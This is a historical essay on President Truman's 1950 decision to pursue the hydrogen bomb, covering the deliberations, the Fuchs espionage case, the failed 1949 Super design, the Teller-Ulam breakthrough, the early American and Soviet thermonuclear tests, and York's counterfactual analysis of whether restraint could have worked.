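The best-known words from the meeting are Truman's question, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone supposedly nodded, and Truman said that in that case "we have no choice". The story comes from Arneson, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. Because it is second-hand, historians should be careful about treating it as a transcript.

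If Truman did ask whether the Soviets could build a Super, he already had an answer. The commissioners had told him in November that the Soviets probably could, in about the same time as the United States. It would have been more useful to ask whether the Soviets would build one regardless of what he did, but nobody in the room could have answered that with a simple yes.

### What Truman ordered, and what the public heard

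In his letter to Lilienthal on 31 January, Truman (1950) directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. He left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Department of Defense, and he forbade the release of any further official information about it without his approval.

This was already somewhat more than an order to investigate. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, William Foster, a later acting secretary of defense, reminded his colleagues that Truman also wanted the necessary ordnance and the means of carrying the bomb developed at the same time. The government would not have needed an aircraft to carry the Super if it had only wanted to know whether the bomb would explode.

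Truman described the decision differently in public. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He said the work would go on until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not mention feasibility or say that the pace of the work was about to change.

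Truman had chosen the calmest wording available, but The New York Times reported the next morning that he had ordered the hydrogen bomb built. That was not yet what his secret order said, though it became accurate about five weeks later. Johnson and the Joint Chiefs soon asked for all-out development, including plants for quantity production and the means of delivery. The Special Committee considered the request and reported on 9 March that Los Alamos was already working as hard as it could toward a first test in the spring of 1952, and that there were "no known additional steps" that would speed it up.

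The following day Truman secretly declared the work "of the highest urgency" and told the Commission to plan for quantity production. Since Los Alamos could not work any faster, the order mainly affected production. It led to five new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, that could make both plutonium and tritium.

Truman gave this order before receiving the strategic review he had commissioned in January, which Nitze and his staff delivered in April as NSC 68. If the second recommendation had survived, Truman would have had to wait for the review or set aside his own instruction. Johnson therefore gained something important when Acheson agreed to drop that recommendation.

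Lilienthal had wanted the review to slow the Super and reduce the country's dependence on nuclear weapons, but it did not turn out that way. Nitze's staff recommended a rapid build-up of conventional forces, but they also wanted a stronger atomic arsenal. Bundy calls their paper "the canonical statement of unremitting cold war".

### Did Truman know about Klaus Fuchs?

On 27 January Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, confessed in Britain to spying for the Soviet Union. He had taken part in the laboratory's discussions of the Super. Truman announced his decision four days later, but the timing alone does not show that the confession influenced him.

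According to *The H-Bomb Delay*, a later chronology in Time, the Special Committee tensely discussed the chance that Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start, and then Acheson and Johnson outvoted Lilienthal. But Lilienthal signed the report. The chronology also gives the Commission's vote as two for, two against and one undecided, which does not match the memorandum of 9 November.

Arneson, who was at the meeting, wrote that a British diplomat had brought the news to the State Department on the day of the confession. He recalled that it was in the back of everyone's mind on 31 January but did not dominate the discussion. He misremembered the under secretary who received the diplomat as Robert Murphy, who was ambassador to Belgium that month, as the documents listed in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* show. But he had no obvious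 reason to play down the spy case, since emphasizing it would have made the decision look more justified.

Acheson could have told Truman about Fuchs's confession before the meeting, but neither Arneson nor Bundy describes anyone doing so. It would have made little difference, because Truman had told Acheson eight days before Fuchs confessed that the Chiefs' position made good sense. Bundy reasonably concludes that the confession came too late to influence the decision, although it would have strongly influenced a president who was leaning against the bomb. It may have mattered more in March, after the arrest became public.

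### Had Truman decided from the start?

Bernstein argues that Truman made up his mind before he set the deliberations in motion, and that the Special Committee served to ratify a choice that was "virtually inevitable". Two of its three members favoured the bomb, so the result was predictable. As early as October, Souers had told Strauss that Truman wanted him to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

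The evidence shows that Truman was strongly inclined to go ahead but had not quite decided. He could have wanted the question on his desk quickly without having answered it. Bernstein describes Truman in November as under pressure from McMahon and the Chiefs and "being pushed in that direction", which is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's claim that pressure did not affect Truman. But Truman had given up hope of international control and did not expect relations with Moscow to improve. The opponents needed to give him a reason to change course, and they had few opportunities to do it.

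Oppenheimer gave up one of those opportunities early. He had hoped to take the Committee's case to the White House, but went to Acheson first, in early November. Acheson said he wished he could agree, but did not see how Truman "could survive a policy of not making the H-bomb". Oppenheimer concluded that the Committee's position would fail and that there was no point in asking to see the president.

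### Pressure from Congress

Acheson's remark to Oppenheimer came within days of the General Advisory Committee's report, before the Special Committee existed and before Truman had seen most of the arguments. It suggests that domestic politics limited the choice from the beginning. Critics already accused Acheson of losing China, and he did not want to defend a decision that they could describe as leaving the country weak. Bundy found that McMahon privately hinted to the White House that Congress would react nastily if he did not get a crash program.

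Arneson rejected this explanation and insisted that the responsible officials had reached the decision in an orderly way, whatever people said about McMahon's and Strauss's pleading. He quoted Truman's response to McMahon's long letter: "We'll answer Brien in due course, after we've made up our own minds."

Arneson was defending a process he had helped to run, and Acheson's reply to Lilienthal on 31 January is evidence against Arneson's account. Congress clearly affected the timing. Fear of a public fight led Truman to ask for an early report and gave Acheson his reason for refusing to let the review come first. It is harder to show that Congress changed the decision, since Truman and Acheson had both come to distrust the Soviet Union for their own reasons.

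Bundy's subtler criticism of Acheson is that he treated public and congressional opinion as fixed. A president can try to change opinion, and only Truman could have explained to the country why a Soviet Super need not be a disaster, but no one asked him to try.

### Secrecy, and the lobbying that the advisers left to others

Galison and Bernstein report that many scientists afterwards lamented the secrecy and the closed decision-making. The council of the Federation of American Scientists asked for a new high-level commission on atomic policy on 5 February, after Truman had already given the order.

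Secrecy hurt the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. The General Advisory Committee agreed to keep its recommendations strictly confidential and let others distribute its report. Rabi later regretted that the members had left the lobbying to their opponents. The bomb's supporters also kept the secret from the public, but they lobbied tirelessly within the government. Strauss pressed Johnson and McMahon, McMahon pressed Truman, and military enthusiasts pressed the Joint Chiefs.

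The advisers' restraint affected the majority's position less than Rabi's regret might suggest. Acheson, whose opinion mattered most after Truman's, gave both Oppenheimer and Conant a long hearing. They failed because they had no good answer when he asked why Stalin would follow an American example, and more meetings would not have given them one.

Fermi and Rabi did have part of an answer, in the detection of tests, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it, and they did not press it themselves. Their proposal needed an advocate who understood both the physics and the diplomacy. Oppenheimer was the obvious candidate, and Bundy thought he stated the proposal more clearly than they had. But that autumn Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

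An open debate might not have saved the advice. The commissioners who opposed the Super wanted one and presumably expected it to help them. But when Truman announced his decision, the Joint Committee urged "utmost speed", and Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control in 1946, called it a "wise decision", according to *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Bundy found no audible complaint about how Truman had decided. People might have responded differently if they had been consulted before the decision was made, but their reaction gave little sign of a suppressed public demand for restraint.

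### A bargain between departments

The political scientist Warner Schilling offered another explanation in 1961, in an article subtitled *How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*. He saw the January order as a minimal decision that let the work go forward and left the harder choices for later. In *Super Bomb* (2019), Ken Young and Schilling traced the wider conflict to the separate interests of the Commission, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House.

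This closely fits what happened on 31 January. Johnson got the work he wanted and had the clause on production removed. Lilienthal got a review, though not the one he had asked for. Acheson got a report that all three could sign. The departments' habits also help explain why the staff work was so narrow. Pentagon officials said little until their superiors had approved a common position, State Department officials waited to learn what Acheson wanted, and the Commission's officials disagreed among themselves.

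Bargaining explains the form of the order better than it explains why the order accelerated research. Departments that wanted only to postpone a hard choice could have continued research at the existing rate, an even smaller decision. They chose to accelerate it because Johnson, Acheson and Truman all leaned that way. The choices left open in January did not stay open long, since Truman ordered planning for quantity production less than six weeks later.

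### Build it or renounce it

Bundy thought that Truman made the right decision on the issue as his officials presented it, but that they had presented it badly. Truman saw a choice between making the Super as fast as possible and giving it up while the Soviets remained free to build it. Framed that way, the decision was easy, and Truman made it in a seven-minute meeting.

The State Department's paper included continued research at the existing rate as one of its three courses. In the text he published, Arneson argued at length against renunciation and delay but said almost nothing about this middle course. None of the officials championed it, and neither did the advisers. The Committee's unanimous advice against a crash program was compatible with slow research, but the majority had also asked for a promise never to build the weapon. That made it easy for Acheson to reject all their advice,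 including their advice on pace, where the Joint Chiefs' position was not so far from theirs.

Bundy blames this partly on what he calls polarization. He thinks Oppenheimer was so disgusted by the campaign of Lawrence, Teller and Strauss that he opposed the Super altogether instead of offering them faster research alongside an attempt at agreement. Bundy writes that it is otherwise hard to explain how Oppenheimer could accept on 21 October that the country had to explore the weapon and flatly oppose it nine days later. But Oppenheimer gave a simpler explanation in 1957, saying he had gone along with Conant. Lilienthal's hostility to Strauss is a clearer example of polarization.

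Bundy's most serious criticism is that Truman handed the question to three men and approved their answer instead of trying to understand the question himself. The commissioners' November memorandum had mentioned both the detection of Soviet tests and the minority's conditional pledge. Together these suggested another possibility, but nobody connected them for Truman.

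## Did the technical forecasts hold up?

The Super that both sides argued about in 1949 never worked. Calculations at Los Alamos in 1950 showed that it would need far more tritium than people had assumed, and that even then its fuel would probably not burn. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, which nobody in the 1949 debate had foreseen. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb based on it on 1 November 1952, three years and two days after the General Advisory Committee's report and well within the five years the Committee had allowed.

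### The 1949 design fails on paper

A fission bomb had to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, and the burning then had to spread through a much larger mass of pure deuterium. In the autumn of 1949 many people thought a very small amount of tritium would be enough for the first step. Mark wrote that such estimates were "somewhat subjective", because nobody had done a realistic calculation. Calculations on the ENIAC, the most advanced computer of 1946, had given promising results for that year's conference on the Super, but the physicists had left out several important effects because the computer was too small to handle them.

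In December 1949 a Los Alamos group began preparing a better calculation for the ENIAC, which would take about six months to set up. Some people feared the machine would be too slow, according to Teller's account in Time's *The Work of Many Men*. So Ulam and another mathematician, Cornelius Everett, started a simplified version by hand.

They were about halfway through the work when Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950. By the end of February they knew they had assumed far too little tritium. They wrote up the result on 9 March, the day before Truman secretly told the Commission to plan for quantity production.

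Ulam and Everett tried again with more tritium, but the surrounding deuterium still cooled instead of igniting. On 21 June Ulam told the laboratory's weapons committee that the bomb, "even if feasible", would need tritium equivalent to at least 100 kilograms of plutonium. The ENIAC calculation began that month. According to Fitzpatrick's history of the Los Alamos program, *Making Light of the Light Elements*, the team tried various mixtures and found no sign that the deuterium would ignite. Fermi visited that summer and worked with Ulam on whether burning, once started, would spread through the deuterium. Their results were also discouraging.

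Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. In November Oppenheimer wrote to the Commission that the minimum was now three to five kilograms. Bradbury reported the same month that early success with the original design was much less likely than people had thought. He told visiting officials that a test would have to wait until at least 1954.

This was strong evidence against the design, but not proof. The team had not run all the ENIAC problems to the end, and Mark warned the advisers that one problem contained too many unknowns. A full calculation needed a computer that was not ready until about the end of 1952. The first two full calculations ran at Princeton between February and July 1953, after the other design had worked. By Mark's account, they took about as many arithmetic steps as Los Alamos had performed in its history, apart from those done on its own new computer.

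Serber blamed Teller for the earlier optimism. He told Fitzpatrick that Teller was always "overly optimistic" and had influenced the people who did the calculations. Fitzpatrick thinks it too strong to say that Teller cheated, since others did most of the work. Others had also been too hopeful. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was no clear technical program when Truman made his decision, and that the new calculations showed how shaky the optimism of 1949 had been.

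The failure also bears on how much Fuchs's spying could have helped a Soviet program. Fuchs knew the 1946 design, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that nearly every important assumption behind it proved wrong within months of Truman's decision. Bethe concluded in 1952 that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

### What a gram of tritium cost

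Tritium was expensive mainly because reactors had to make it from neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. A neutron captured by lithium produces one atom of tritium, with a mass of 3. A neutron captured by ordinary uranium leads to one atom of plutonium, with a mass of 239. The same number of neutrons therefore makes the same number of atoms of either material, but the plutonium weighs far more:

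plutonium given up for each gram of tritium = 239 ÷ 3 ≈ 80 grams

Teller and the physicist John Wheeler used this ratio in a report of August 1950. It explains why a few kilograms of tritium mattered so much:

| Estimate | Tritium | Plutonium given up |
|---|---|---|
| Bradbury's request for a 1952 test, December 1949 | 250 grams | 20 kilograms |
| Ulam's estimate for a Super, June 1950 | about 1.25 kilograms or more | 100 kilograms or more |
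| Oppenheimer's minimum for a Super, November 1950 | 3 to 5 kilograms | 240 to 400 kilograms |

In December 1949, DuBridge estimated that producing the tritium for one Super would mean building four fewer fission bombs, and that the other fissionable material would mean four fewer again. He did not have the later tritium figures of three to five kilograms. If he was assuming about the 250 grams that Bradbury requested that month, the later figures would have meant 48 to 80 fewer fission bombs, or 52 to 84 with the other fissionable material included. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could be about as effective as a Super against any realistic target, so building one Super to the 1949 design would have meant giving up more bombs than the thirty needed to match it.

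The Committee left the question of cost open in October 1949, and the 1950 calculations were very unfavorable to the Super. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) wrote that Ulam's result had cast serious doubt on the economic case for the program.

### A different bomb

The General Advisory Committee met at Los Alamos at the end of October 1950. Fermi suggested that if burning could spread through deuterium at all, compressing the deuterium would help. Teller replied that new "tricks" might be possible but that compression was not one of them.

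A few months later Teller and Ulam proposed a new design in which energy from a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel before it burned. They described it in a report of 9 March 1951, a year after Ulam and Everett had written up their first bad result. Fitzpatrick also credits the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann, and people have argued ever since about how much each man contributed. The new design did not rely on tritium, so the worst problem of 1950 largely disappeared. A small fission explosion could still ignite a fusion explosion of any size, which was the feature that had alarmed the advisers.

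Bethe called the discovery accidental. Teller later called compressing deuterium an "obvious solution" that people had raised many times and he had dismissed.

Preparations for George, a test in the Greenhouse series at Eniwetok in the Pacific in spring 1951, contributed to the discovery. York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Teller and Ulam had their idea during the last calculations for George. The test was meant to show that fusion could proceed under ideal conditions, and it produced the first sustained burning of deuterium and tritium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*. A second Greenhouse test, Item, successfully tried out the boosted bomb.

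The Committee had written in 1949 that no experiment short of a full test would make anyone much more confident in a design. The George test explosion was a partial exception because it provided useful information about fusion before anyone had built a Super. It did not show that the new design would work, but Teller compared it to a pilot plant and said that nobody would have had the confidence to go on without such a test.

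In June 1951 the Committee met at Princeton to consider the new design. Teller remembered Oppenheimer calling the idea "wonderful" when he heard about it just before the meeting. The minutes, which Galison and Bernstein quote, are more restrained, describing "a certainly interesting, possibly encouraging line of attack". But the Committee supported the work and encouraged Los Alamos to go ahead.

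In September, Los Alamos put the physicist Marshall Holloway in charge of building the bomb. Teller, who had wanted to lead a separate division, resigned. The laboratory spent the next year developing his idea.

### Mike, King and Bravo

The first full test, Mike, took place at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons, hundreds of times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Oppenheimer had joked in 1949 that a Super might have to travel by ox cart. Mike used liquid deuterium, which needed refrigeration, and the whole apparatus was far too heavy for any bomber.

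Later that month the United States tested King, a pure fission bomb with a yield of 500 kilotons. Bethe had proposed such a bomb as a substitute for the Super, but it became a backup instead.

The Bravo test, at Bikini on 1 March 1954, used a solid fuel and a design that engineers could readily adapt for an aircraft. It yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, according to the caption in a 2025 reissue of Bethe's *1950*, an article on the hydrogen bomb.

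Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands about 100 miles to the east. American authorities evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders, many of whom developed radiation burns. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members suffered radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

The yields make it possible to revisit the argument about military value. McMahon had assumed that an ordinary atomic bomb would destroy about 7 square miles. If that bomb had the average 1949 yield of 25 kilotons, the two-thirds rule gives these areas of blast damage:

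| Test | Yield | Area destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| King | 500 kilotons | about 50 square miles |
| Mike | 10 megatons | about 380 square miles |
| Bravo | 15 megatons | about 500 square miles |

McMahon put the area of Moscow at 120 square miles. Three bombs like King could have covered it, at least on paper, while most of the area Mike could have covered would have been outside the city. This supports the Committee's view that few targets were large enough to need a Super. But one aircraft can deliver one hydrogen bomb more easily than three aircraft can deliver three fission bombs, especially if many bombers fail to get through.

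### How many Supers would poison the air?

The forecast about radioactivity changed fastest. On 9 November 1949 the commissioners told Truman that "perhaps ten" Supers might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Their figure matched the low end of a 1945 estimate by Los Alamos scientists that 10 to 100 Supers would put the human race in peril, according to Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take*.

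Sixteen days later, on 25 November, Strauss told Truman that studies requested by the Commission had raised the number to "many hundreds". *Radioactive Contamination of the Atmosphere by Super Bombs* (Anderson, 1949), a Los Alamos report, gave a still higher limit of about 1,200 bombs of 40 megatons each. It is dated 29 November, so Strauss was not citing the finished report.

Anderson's figure was for carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon that a Super's neutrons would make from nitrogen in the air. He thought fission products might set a lower limit, but he had less confidence in that estimate because scientists knew less about how they behaved in the body.

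The number rose from about ten to more than a thousand in less than three weeks. Strauss was right that the warning of 9 November was much too pessimistic by the standards of the time. But Anderson took the dose then allowed for radiation workers and applied it to everyone on earth. Regulators later set much lower limits for the general public, which would reduce his number considerably.

His estimate also concerned pollution spread through the whole atmosphere. Bravo released about one three-thousandth of the total energy he thought the world could tolerate, yet it injured people on islands and a ship far outside the blast area. Strauss's "many hundreds" did not account for this danger. The majority of the Committee had worried about global effects from a few Supers. They had the scale wrong, but they were right that radioactivity would harm people in countries not at war, and that this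 made the weapon different from a large conventional bomb.

### Timing, power and military value

The timing forecasts are the easiest to score, but the result depends on whether one judges them against Mike (a test device) or Bravo (close to a usable weapon).

| Forecast | Time to Mike | Time to Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949: better than even chance within five years | 3 years | 4 years 4 months |
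| Atomic Energy Commission, November 1949: probably at least three years | 8 days short of 3 years | 4 years 4 months |
| Strauss, November 1949: perhaps about two years | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 3 months |

The Committee's forecast was the best of these by either measure, and the commissioners' minimum was nearly exact for the Mike test. But one success cannot show that "better than even" was the right probability. The Committee assumed a determined effort, which is roughly what happened, though its members had in mind a design that failed. Given the 1950 calculations, their odds for that design were too generous.

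Strauss's estimate of two years was too optimistic because in November 1949 nobody had a workable idea for the bomb. Two years was a reasonable estimate for turning such an idea into a test, since Teller and Ulam's report came only twenty months before Mike. The mistake was more serious than an ordinary scheduling error because Strauss had used his estimate to suggest that the Soviets might already be close to finishing.

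In October 1949, Bradbury told members of the Joint Committee that he would try to have a proven Super by the middle of 1952. He had a proven bomb only a few months after that date, but it used a different design.

Both sides also benefited from faster computers, which they had not included in their forecasts. Mark wrote that Los Alamos did nearly all the calculations for Mike between mid-1951 and mid-1952, and that it could not have done them that quickly with the computers of two years earlier. A standard calculation for a fission bomb took three months in 1945, six weeks in 1950 and two days in 1952. He thought the hydrogen bomb would have taken many more years with the older machines. The five-year forecast might well have failed if computers had improved more slowly.

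Both sides were right about the weapon's power. The Committee had described a bomb 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing ones, and the yields of Mike and Bravo fell within that range when compared with the average American weapon of 1949. The weapon also had no inherent upper limit on its yield, as both sides had expected.

The forecast of doubtful military value was less accurate. The commissioners had told Truman that a Super program might not greatly increase the area the country could destroy by 1956. The Department of Energy later put the arsenal's total yield at about 73 megatons in 1953 and about 9,200 in 1956, with hydrogen bombs accounting for most of the increase. The area the arsenal could destroy grew by a smaller factor than its yield, but it still increased greatly.

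The main reason was the number of fission bombs that would have to be given up to build each Super. Without the need for tritium, DuBridge's figure would have fallen from eight to four, if the rest of his estimate still applied. By his own reasoning, the weapon would then have been about twice as efficient as he had told Lilienthal.

A larger area of destruction was not necessarily useful. Foster wrote in 1952 that about a hundred deliverable hydrogen bombs would have "the greatest possible significance". York thought the existing fission bombs would have kept the country safe, with King for the few targets that needed it. No war tested either view. Mike's success did not refute the Committee's claim that atomic bombs would be an adequate reprisal, which remains a judgment about deterrence.

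### Whom did the new design vindicate?

The advisers had not predicted that the original Super would fail. They had given the bomb a better than even chance, while Serber, who was not on the Committee, had said flatly that the design would not work. The failure does support their advice against an all-out effort in 1949. If the Commission had switched its reactors to tritium at once, it would have lost a large amount of plutonium for a bomb that probably could not burn.

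The actual loss of plutonium was much smaller than forecast. Hanford never adopted the most demanding schedule for making tritium, partly because the Super looked doubtful by the end of 1950. The new Savannah River reactors could make plutonium instead once the bomb no longer needed much tritium.

The advocates were right that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and a determined effort produced one quickly. Truman's order probably helped. The number of theorists at Los Alamos rose from 22 at the end of 1949 to 45 two years later, and Wheeler joined the work full time in March 1950. But the advocates had wanted a crash program on a particular design that turned out to be wrong. The program succeeded because of an idea that Teller himself had rejected a few months earlier.

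It is also unclear how much the discovery depended on Truman's order. York described George as a response to the Soviet test. Mark dated the first calculations behind George to October 1949, before Truman had received any formal advice, and Fitzpatrick traces an early version to the laboratory's plans of August 1948. A slower program could perhaps have produced the idea. Having more people work on the problem made the discovery more likely, but nobody could have planned when it would happen.

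The majority had opposed ever building a Super, for reasons that had little to do with tritium. The new design was worse by that reasoning, because it made the weapon cheaper and no less destructive. Fitzpatrick takes the Committee's change of attitude at the Princeton meeting as a sign that its objections had been mostly technical. That does not fit the majority's own words or Oppenheimer's testimony that they had disliked the weapon rather than doubted that anyone could make it.

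A likelier explanation is that the question had changed. In 1949 the Committee advised on whether the country should build the bomb. By June 1951 Truman had made that decision, and the Committee was advising on which design to pursue. Oppenheimer's own later explanation gave more weight to the quality of the idea. Either way, the members' support at Princeton does not show that they had been wrong to oppose the earlier program.

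The Joint Chiefs and Teller had both argued that the country needed to know more, and this argument held up best. Bradbury wrote in December 1949 that the questions about the weapon needed better research before anyone could answer them "without recourse to hypothesis or wishful thinking". He was right, but the first important answer did not require a crash program. Ulam and Everett had begun their calculation with desk calculators before Truman's order, and they had a result four weeks after it.

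## Was there a race, and could restraint have worked?

Soviet physicists were studying a hydrogen bomb before the debate in Washington began, and Stalin's government made the weapon a high priority at about the same time as Truman did. American restraint would almost certainly not have stopped them. Restraint would probably still have been safe for a few years, provided Washington was ready to change its mind. A mutual ban on testing was a better idea than racing or giving up the bomb unilaterally. Stalin would probably have refused a ban, but the United States would have lost little by offering it, and nobody presented it to Truman as a plan.

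### The Soviet program

The possibility of a superbomb was public knowledge from October 1945. The physicist Marcus Oliphant, speaking in Birmingham, England, said that scientists could now make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as the ones used against Japan, and he thought a thousand times was possible too. The Times of London reported this on 19 October. Five days later the leaders of the Soviet atomic project considered the question, according to Goncharov's three-part history in Physics Today (1996). Goncharov joined the Soviet program in 1952 and helped develop and test its 1955 bomb.

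The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led the Soviet government to start a major, high-priority hydrogen bomb program, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* dates the high-priority programs in both countries to late 1949 or early 1950. In 1950 the physicist Yuli Khariton became director of operations for building the first Soviet thermonuclear devices, according to Physics Today. Bundy, who had only the Soviet accounts available in 1982, found no sign in them that Stalin or his scientists had hesitated. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that two national decisions had brought the world into the thermonuclear age, and that neither government had asked the other whether there was an alternative.

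Soviet physicists worked on two designs. One followed Teller's Super of 1946, which used a tube of liquid deuterium. Andrei Sakharov, who later became a famous dissident, suggested the other, which alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium. His colleagues called it the Layer Cake. It was easier to make work than the tube, but Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* explains that it could hold only a limited amount of fusion fuel, which limited its power.

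Oppenheimer had thought the Soviet atomic program "quite imitative" and hoped its work on fusion would be too. He was right about the tube, but the Soviets had not copied the Layer Cake, which was the first design they tested.

### How useful was Fuchs?

Fuchs learned about the Super during his last few months at Los Alamos and left for Britain in June 1946. He had attended that April's conference on the Super and could describe its tube design in detail. But he could not have learned about the Teller-Ulam design there, because nobody at the laboratory thought of it until 1951.

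Bethe therefore thought Fuchs had probably done the Soviet program more harm than good. In a 1952 letter to Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, he wrote that Americans could be happy if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, because they would have "wasted a lot of effort on a project without military ..." (quoted in Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*).

Teller thought the old design was closer to the new one than Bethe believed, and he pointed out that Fuchs had worked with von Neumann on a bomb that used a version of radiation implosion. Radiation implosion, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fuel, became an essential part of the Teller-Ulam design. Alex Wellerstein and Edward Geist describe the dispute in "The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb" (*Physics Today*, 2017).

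Events in the Soviet Union fit Bethe's view better. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb*, Soviet physicists studied the tube for years before concluding by 1953 that it was a dead end. Los Alamos had reached much the same conclusion in 1950. If the Soviets had recognised the importance of radiation implosion in what Fuchs knew, they would have had little reason to work on the tube for so long.

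Bethe's view still needs some qualification. Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) says that espionage helped early Soviet theoretical work on thermonuclear ignition, but that Soviet physicists developed many important ideas independently. Fuchs also showed the Soviets that the Americans took the Super seriously enough to hold a secret conference on it. That knowledge may have been more useful than the design to a government deciding whether to start a program.

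### The tests of 1953 and 1955

The Soviet government had first wanted to test the Layer Cake in 1952. By 1951 this was clearly unrealistic, and on 29 December of that year the Council of Ministers passed a resolution setting the test for March 1953. The Soviets had therefore already scheduled their first thermonuclear test when the Americans exploded Mike ten months later. On 2 December 1952, a month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, sent its managers a memo about it.

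The Soviets tested the Layer Cake at Semipalatinsk on 12 August 1953. It yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. American scientists analysed the fallout and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb, as Bethe, who chaired the committee, later confirmed. They meant that the design, unlike Teller and Ulam's, could not be scaled up without limit. Wellerstein and Geist call this downgrading "a curious reflex" with nationalistic overtones.

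They have a point, because the Layer Cake was small enough to drop from an aircraft, while Mike weighed 65 to 70 tons. The Soviets had therefore tested a more practical thermonuclear weapon than any the Americans tested before Bravo, almost seven months later. But the United States had already tested King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb. By the two-thirds rule for blast damage, the Layer Cake would have destroyed about 86 percent of the area that King could.

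The Soviet Union exploded a bomb of a few megatons on 23 November 1955, by York's dating. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said it used "a relatively small quantity of fissionable material" to produce an explosion of several megatons. York took this as confirmation that the Soviets had found the Teller-Ulam design or something like it. The test came three years after Mike and twenty months after Bravo.

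There was therefore a race, in the sense that both governments wanted the same weapon and neither intended to wait for the other. But the United States was well ahead, by about three years, on the weapon that mattered most.

### What Washington knew in January 1950

Truman had none of this information. His officials knew that the Soviets had a fission bomb and competent physicists, and they inferred the rest. The commissioners' estimate that the Soviets could build a Super in about the same time as the United States was a judgment about ability. Acheson's advisers assumed, correctly as it turned out, that the work was under way, but they had no report of a Soviet program.

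The first hard evidence that the Soviets knew about American work on the Super came from Fuchs's confession, four days before Truman's announcement. Officials then overestimated what he had given away. Senator Millard Tydings estimated that the Soviet program had gained "perhaps a year or more", according to Galison and Bernstein. Brigadier General Herbert Loper, of the Military Liaison Committee, estimated the most the Soviets might have achieved and concluded that their hydrogen bomb "may be in actual production". At the end of 1950 the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs and no hydrogen bomb.

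Oppenheimer, who knew how little there had been to steal, judged the value of Fuchs's information much better. At a meeting of State and Defense Department officials on 27 February 1950, he said that if the Soviets had made any progress using it, "they were marvelous indeed".

His view did not prevail. Galison and Bernstein conclude that fear of what Fuchs had revealed helped push Truman into his 10 March order to prepare for quantity production. A bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve against the Soviet Union also influenced him. The March order rested partly on a wrong guess about the Soviets, although the guess behind the January decision turned out to be correct.

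American officials remained unsure of their lead even after they had tested Mike. Strauss told the Joint Committee's staff in December 1952 that the test did not mean the country had any lead over the Russians. In August 1953 Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, warned Strauss that the Soviets might be progressing faster than the Americans. Rabi had opposed the Super, and if even he could believe this in 1953, Truman had little chance of knowing in 1950 that he had time to spare.

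### York's two alternative worlds

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had taken the Committee's advice. In both of his alternative histories, the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 and the Soviet Union continues its own program anyway.

York also assumed that the United States would vigorously follow the rest of the advice by improving fission bombs and developing the boosted bomb. It would have tested King by November 1952, and perhaps earlier, since the date of that test series depended on the more complicated Mike device. The Soviet Layer Cake test in August 1953 would then have brought the Soviets level with the United States in the power of a single bomb, but not ahead.

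American scientists would quickly have discovered from the debris that the explosion was partly thermonuclear. York was sure that Washington would then have begun a large crash program, with broader support than the 1950 program had. If it had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested Mike in April 1956. He seems to have counted from Truman's secret order of 10 March 1950. Counting from the January announcement gives mid-May.

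York thought the later program would probably have been faster. Theorists would have had three more years to work on the problem, the 1951 test of the boosted bomb would have provided data on fusion, and much better computers would have been available. He estimated that the American test would have taken place between September 1955 and April 1956.

York's two alternative histories differ only in when the Soviets get a superbomb. He thought that without the American Mike test, they would most probably not have had one until 1957 or 1958. In what he called the worst plausible case, they would have tested one in November 1955, as they actually did.

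| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Layer Cake | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 9 months to 3 years | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

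York argued that five months would have made little difference, because it takes a long time to go from a first test to a large number of usable weapons. The United States had more production capacity, so it would have had the advantage during that period. He concluded that the common belief that disaster would have followed if Truman had taken the advice was "almost surely wrong".

This is a strong answer to Strauss, who believed that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". Strauss wrote that if the United States had begun only after the Soviet test, there was no reason to think it would have been allowed time to catch up. But he would have to explain what the Soviets could have done with a lead of a few months and a handful of superbombs against a far larger American stockpile of atomic bombs.

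### Which advice does York's argument support?

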